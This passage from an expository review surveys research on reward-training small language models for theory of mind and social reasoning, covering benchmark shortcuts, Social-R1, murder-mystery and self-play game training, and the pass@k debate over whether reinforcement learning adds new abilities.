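The results on nested beliefs were stranger. Before this training, the model scored 65.8 per cent on Hi-ToM's first-order questions and 34.2 per cent on its fourth-order ones, which involve four nested beliefs and would also be harder for a person. One copy trained on first-, second- and third-order questions, then scored 73.3 per cent on new first-order questions and 94.2 per cent on fourth-order ones. Another copy trained only on fourth-order questions, and its first-order score fell to 35.0 per cent. A model that could really follow four nested beliefs should have little trouble with one, so Sarangi and Salam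 concluded that the copies had learned patterns in how the program generates its stories.

*Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, a 2026 version of the paper, adds that scores on unfamiliar tests sometimes improved during training. These gains came and went unpredictably, and a gain on one test didn't extend to the others.

A few months before the first version, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had reported much broader gains in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a newly generated Hi-ToM-style set, again without fourth-order questions. The most accurate model, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long inputs, improved from 17.8 to 94.5 per cent on these harder fourth-order questions, from 41.5 to 77.2 per cent on ExploreToM stories rewritten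 as longer, more natural narratives, and from 54.9 to 81.1 per cent on ToMi, a similar set it had not trained on. The training made no difference to its results on school mathematics problems.

Lu and colleagues doubted that all their models had learned to reason about beliefs. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 85.8 per cent on the fourth-order questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its accuracy on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88 per cent shorter, and it often gave hardly any reasoning. Models trained only to imitate correct answers did about as well as the reward-trained ones.

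The best 7-billion-parameter model did write useful reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini this reasoning with the conclusions removed, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose above that of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. So at least one model seems to have learned to track who knew what, although its score alone couldn't show this.

### A shortcut that works for the wrong reason

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a rule that explains much of this. The rule answers a Hi-ToM question by giving the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left. It ignores everyone else in the question, yet it is right 95 per cent of the time overall. On third- and fourth-order questions, which look hardest, it is right 99 per cent of the time, so a model that learned the rule would do best on those.

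Suppose Carla leaves while the beans are in a crate. Anne and Ben watch someone move them to an envelope, and then Anne leaves. Anne thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks the beans are in the crate, because Anne and Ben both know that Carla missed the move. The rule wrongly gives the envelope, because the beans were there when Anne left. It can score 99 per cent only because Hi-ToM contains very few third- and fourth-order stories in which it fails.

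Zhong and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in eight popular question sets. They asked a language model to propose simple rules, then tested each one. They also checked whether superficial features, such as an answer's length, revealed the correct choice. Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi failed these checks, while OpenToM and three others passed.

All three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets were therefore flawed, but their main held-out set was not. Their models may have failed on OpenToM because the training questions rewarded shortcuts, in which case the result is weaker evidence about reward training itself. Lu and colleagues' test questions all came from the flawed sets or were built the same way, so their gains may partly reflect shortcuts that several sets share.

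To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on each type of training set. Reward training on ExploreToM raised the model's score on that benchmark from 62.0 to 94.3 per cent but lowered its Hi-ToM score from 43.6 to 35.3. Training on OpenToM produced the transfer that Sarangi and Salam had not found.

| Training on OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
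| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reward, with written reasoning | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Training the model only on OpenToM's first-order questions raised its second-order score from 45.7 per cent to 74.3 per cent with reward and to 65.3 per cent with imitation. When the researchers changed a detail that reversed the answer, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points for the reward-trained model and by 17.1 for the imitation-trained model.

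Small models can therefore learn something about beliefs that works outside the training set, provided the questions can't be answered by a trick. But the transfer was modest. Reward training added about 43 points on OpenToM itself but only 3 on ToMATO, whose stories are conversations.

None of these experiments tests interactive learning. They all use a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the model's answers don't affect what the characters in the story do next. They show what reward training can do without a partner, which is useful for comparison, but a model might learn more, or less, from a partner who responds.

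They also don't show whether improving a model's answers improves its interactions with people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* that gains on fixed theory-of-mind tests do not always lead to better performance in live interactions. This fits the earlier finding that models can pass belief tests posed as questions but fail the same tests when they have to act.

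### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Another way to discourage shortcuts is to reward good reasoning. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on 700 multiple-choice questions that experts had designed to defeat shortcuts. A question from ToMBench, an existing public test, shows how shortcuts go wrong. Grimmo, a robot who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human, spins with his arms out, and the question is what he might be imitating. The story compares his movement to a dancer's, but the right answer is a glowing mushroom, because Grimmo can't have seen a dancer.

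The reward depended on the answer and three features of the reasoning. GPT-4o checked whether the model identified the relevant cues, interpreted them, worked out the characters' goals and only then chose a response. A separate reward model assessed whether each step was accurate and based on the story. The last component penalised repetition and reasoning that was too short or too long.

Six of the tests used question sets that weren't part of the training. The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

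| Test | Untrained | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| SimpleToM | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| Average | 61.4 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers to good questions. Rewarding the reasoning added only 2 points to this average, largely because of Hi-ToM. It helped the 4-billion-parameter model more, whose average rose from 61.4 to 68.0 per cent with the answer reward and to 72.7 with the full reward.

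The reward changed how the models reasoned. The 8-billion-parameter model trained only on answers often started discussing the options before it had analysed the story, while the fully trained model hardly mentioned them until the end. When people checked 80 examples, the fully trained model interpreted the social cues correctly in 77.5 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for a version trained without the accuracy component. The difference is about five examples, which is weak evidence by itself.

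The most striking result is on SimpleToM, where Wu and colleagues' model scored 96.8 per cent without being reminded of what it had inferred. Larger models often failed to apply their inferences on this test without a reminder. Closing this part of the gap between knowing and applying may therefore not require a conversation partner, at least when the model only has to choose an answer.

### From murder mysteries to mathematics

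Some researchers make the bolder claim that practice with other agents improves reasoning in general. In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on murder-mystery games in which characters question each other, look for clues and vote on who the killer is. Their method treats every action by the winning side as a good example and every action by the losing side as a bad one. It also balances the number of examples from each side so that the model doesn't learn mainly from whichever role is easier.

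They report gains of typically 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on mathematics and instruction-following tests, and smaller gains on the MMLU knowledge test. Games with fictional worlds and information revealed in stages helped more than simpler ones. The new method also transferred better than imitating the winners of the same games or learning from those games with an earlier method called MAKTO.

These comparisons suggest that the training method mattered, but they don't show that the social content did. To test that, the researchers would have needed to apply the same method to similar material without other characters, such as logic puzzles. *ToM-Synth* (Hou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reported gains in mathematics, science and logic from training data designed to teach theory of mind, so better mathematics doesn't by itself show that a model has learned from playing with others.

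The murder mystery results give another reason for doubt. In the simple games, villagers beat an untrained killer 40.7 per cent of the time without training and 25.6 per cent of the time after training with MARO. In the complex games, their win rate fell from 58.1 to 42.7 per cent. The judge model, DeepSeek-V3, still scored the trained villagers higher for interaction in both settings. As the killer, the trained model did better in the complex games and about the same in the simple ones.

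The model therefore improved at mathematics and, in the judge's view, at conversation, but the trained villagers identified fewer killers. Better reasoning about suspects therefore probably doesn't explain the gain in mathematics. Practice at writing longer, more organised responses might explain both that gain and the judge's scores, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Self-play in simple games

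In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by having it play against itself in noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (which uses a three-card deck) and a simple trading game. They rewarded it for winning and used no training material from mathematics. They then tested the model on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | No game training | Imitation of 25,000 expert games | Self-play |
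|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The two Qwen models, which had only been pretrained, gained about 10 points, while two models that had already been post-trained gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to reason in an organised way and give a clear answer, which ordinary post-training also teaches.

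Qwen3-4B-Base won an average of 18.7 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash across the three training games and three new ones. Self-play training raised this to 59.5 per cent, but the standard instruction-tuned version of the model won 57.6 per cent without that training.

The social part of the games also seems to have contributed little. The 4-billion-parameter base model reached 43.4 on the reasoning benchmarks after training on poker alone, and adding the other two games brought only 1.1 more points. When Liu and colleagues examined the model's reasoning, they found habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values, which are useful in poker and mathematics but don't require understanding how another person thinks.

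One control suggests that the opponent matters. Training against random moves failed, and training against a fixed model helped only until the learner found that model's weaknesses. In self-play, the opponent improved along with the learner, which continued to win about half its games.

Self-play also needed a correction for the players' different roles. If the first player in noughts and crosses earns 0.3 points on average and the second loses 0.3, a draw, worth 0, should count as a bad result for the first player and a good one for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for that role. Without this correction, the model almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores fell.

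*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added cooperation to the training. Its model, a post-trained Qwen3-4B, learned from noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi. In Hanabi, a card game, teammates see each other's cards but not their own and have to give useful hints. The model also improved in harder games of the same types, for example by 28.7 per cent in a larger poker game and 22.9 per cent in a larger version of Hanabi.

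The researchers then tested it on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, both alone and in two existing systems that combine several models. The models debate in one system and cooperate in the other, AutoGen.

| Model | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| MARSHAL | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL did better than SPIRAL in both groups, though slightly worse alone. One would expect this if MARSHAL had learned something about working with others. In the debates, it was also less likely to ignore what other models had written or go off task.

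However, the differences are small, and some of the benchmarks contain very few questions. The AIME test has 30 problems, so MARSHAL's 10-point gain over the original model in AutoGen amounts to three more correct answers. Those three answers, and two more on another short competition test, account for about 70 per cent of MARSHAL's average gain in AutoGen.

The training partner also had a large effect on transfer. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on noughts and crosses against a fixed expert, it played that game better than the self-play model but was much worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A model trained on poker against a fixed expert scored zero in every game except Kuhn Poker.

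This seems to contradict the experiments with hidden-role games, where self-play collapsed and training one player among fixed partners was stable, but the games are very different. A move in noughts and crosses has the same effect whatever the players say about it, so a pair can't win by inventing a private language. Players in Werewolf win by persuading each other with words, and a model that plays every role can change the effect those words have.

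Hanabi might allow private conventions, because teammates can learn their own meanings for hints. Yuan and colleagues tested the trained model on Hanabi by having it play with itself. The scores therefore show that its skill extends to a harder version of the game, but not that it could cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reward training gives a model new abilities, interaction might teach it social skills that it never learned from text. But if reward training only makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining limits what interaction can add. Researchers have debated this mainly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check.

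Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a test called pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an assistant has to warn Sam that his meeting has moved and warn a visitor that the lift is broken. The table gives its chances of success before and after reward training.

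| Situation | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 100 attempts | After, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's meeting | 10% | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Visitor and lift | 2% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Average | 6% | 40% | 93% | 50% |

Training made a good response to Sam more common, and the trained assistant is almost seven times as successful as the original when each gets one attempt. But the original is ahead when each gets 100 attempts, because it sometimes warns the visitor, which the assistant never does after training.

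Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Reward-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that a base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning, so its successes weren't just lucky guesses.

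They concluded that current reward training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. Imitating a stronger model could teach it new reasoning. They suggested that learning through many turns of interaction might also overcome this limit, but did not test that idea.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about reward training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training let models solve more problems. They argue that ordinary reward training gets stuck because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. The group method used for Werewolf has the same limitation.

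Their solution is to give the model a little help. They let it attempt each problem 256 times to find the ones just within or just beyond its ability. A teacher supplies worked solutions for 20 of these, the model imitates them, and reward training follows. Then they repeat the process with the improved model.

After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. With ordinary reward training, it was 0.5 points lower. Training that includes rewards can therefore extend a model's abilities. But the new reasoning probably came from the teacher, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' main finding.

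The dispute matters less for an assistant's everyday usefulness than it may seem. Sam has only one conversation with the assistant, so a warning it would have given in one of a hundred other conversations doesn't help him. Making that warning reliable would be an improvement even if the model learned nothing new. Several of the social experiments seem to show this kind of improvement. For instance, models in SOTOPIA did better when a small network selected which familiar strategy they should use.

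A loss of variety could still cause problems with new partners. If nine in ten simulated users like a direct answer, training may almost eliminate the gentle question that the tenth prefers. The average score would rise, but the assistant would become less able to adapt to that user.

Unlike a mathematics problem, a partner can also give the model new facts during the task. When Sam says that he thought the meeting was at three, the model reads this before its next reply and can correct his mistake, even if it would never have guessed it. The teacher's worked solutions helped in a similar way, but the model still has to know how to use what it is given. As Cook and colleagues found, it may also need examples before it learns to ask.

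Pass@k on ordinary theory-of-mind questions would be a poor test of whether training gave the model a new ability. With two possible answers, ten random guesses include the right one 99.9 per cent of the time. With Hi-ToM's 15 options, 100 guesses would reach the same rate. A better test would have the original model and the trained one each hold 100 conversations with the same unfamiliar partner, on a task that requires finding out what the partner doesn't know. People would then read the transcripts to check whether the original model ever succeeded by asking the right question, or whether only the trained one did.
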